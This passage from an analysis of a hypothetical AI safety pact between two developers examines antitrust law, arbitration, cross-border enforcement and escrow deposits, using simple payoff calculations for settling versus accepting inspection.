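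The government has been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. At one stage earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety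 talks.

Signing an accord at the White House would probably not protect the companies either. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law even if officials had known of their price scheme and tacitly approved it.

### What the antitrust experts said

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of specialists how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's effects on competition instead of condemning it outright. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

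The objection most damaging to A and B came from a panellist who doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition. The panellist cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding by its members and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous. On this reading, A and B couldn't defend their pact by saying that a race between them is unsafe. They would have to show that the pact hardly restricts competition, or that it improves what customers get.

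A promise to install a safeguard before using a model is easier to defend than a promise to wait six months, because a company that works faster on safeguards can still move ahead. The pact should also not cover prices or release dates, and B should learn no more about A's plans than it needs to.

Some panellists suggested that companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One suggested working through a standard-setting organisation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing routes leave more room to coordinate than the argument over a waiver implies, though they offer different degrees of protection. But a letter from the department wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

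General guidance is also missing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, and asks that new guidelines cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Uncertainty about competition law may be enough to keep developers from learning enough about one another to use a message game. According to Lawfare, companies may avoid cooperating if they think enforcers might object. The International Center for Law & Economics cites OpenAI and Anthropic's joint safety evaluation in 2025, which covered only publicly released models, possibly for antitrust reasons. An evaluation with that limit would not cover A's breach in the original story, which involves a model the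 public never sees.

### The pact's records in other people's lawsuits

The signed statements that make the game enforceable would also interest regulators and plaintiffs. Private arbitration doesn't necessarily keep documents out of their hands. Suppose that an admitted breach, a settlement or an inspector's finding would each expose A to other claims costing *L*. After a challenge, a guilty A compares:

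```
settle:              40 + L
accept inspection:   5 + 0.6 · (100 + L)  =  65 + 0.6L
```

When *L* is above 62.5, the test fails because A prefers the inspection, which gives it a 40% chance of escaping the other claims. Raising the penalty for a finding would fix this, but that is the payment most exposed to the rule against penalties.

If A is guilty, it could also argue that the pact is an illegal restraint of trade, in which case no American court should enforce its fines. But A might hesitate to argue this because it would help customers sue, and customers who prove an antitrust violation can recover three times their losses. B would have the same reason to keep the dispute out of court. The companies might then settle quietly for less than the pact prescribes, and each would expect this from the start.

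### Developers in different countries

If A is in California and B is in China, a judgment that one wins in its home courts may be hard to enforce against the other. Arbitration helps because courts in countries that have joined the New York Convention of 1958, including the US, Britain and China, generally enforce awards made in other member countries. But they may refuse if an award would violate their own public policy. A large fine between competitors, payable to an outsider, is open to that objection both as a penalty and as part of a cartel.

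A deposit with a neutral holder in a third country removes the need to collect money from an unwilling loser. But the deposit has to cover even payments that should never fall due. Suppose each company deposits 100, just enough for the fine and a settlement, and nobody can collect more. After paying the 60, a guilty A has only 40 left for the inspector to take, so an inspection costs it 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 29. That is less than the settlement, so the test fails. The deposit has to be above 118 for A to settle, plus another 20 if A wants to be able to accuse B.

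The deposit can also replace some orders that no foreign court could enforce. B can't get a judge in Beijing to send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco, and a San Francisco judge couldn't send them into one in Beijing. But the pact can require a company that turns the inspector away to forfeit the rest of its deposit, and the inspector can easily report being refused entry. The forfeit would have to be larger than what a guilty company expects to lose by letting the inspector in.

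Taking a company's deposit does not switch off its model, and the company then has nothing more at stake unless it chooses to pay in again. The courts of the deposit holder's country could also freeze the funds while the companies argue. Governments are a greater difficulty, because either company's government might forbid it to admit foreign inspectors on national security grounds, or block payments to the other company. If the pact excused a company whose government had barred inspectors, a guilty company could ask its government to bar them, but without that exception an innocent company could lose its whole deposit because of a decision it had no part in.
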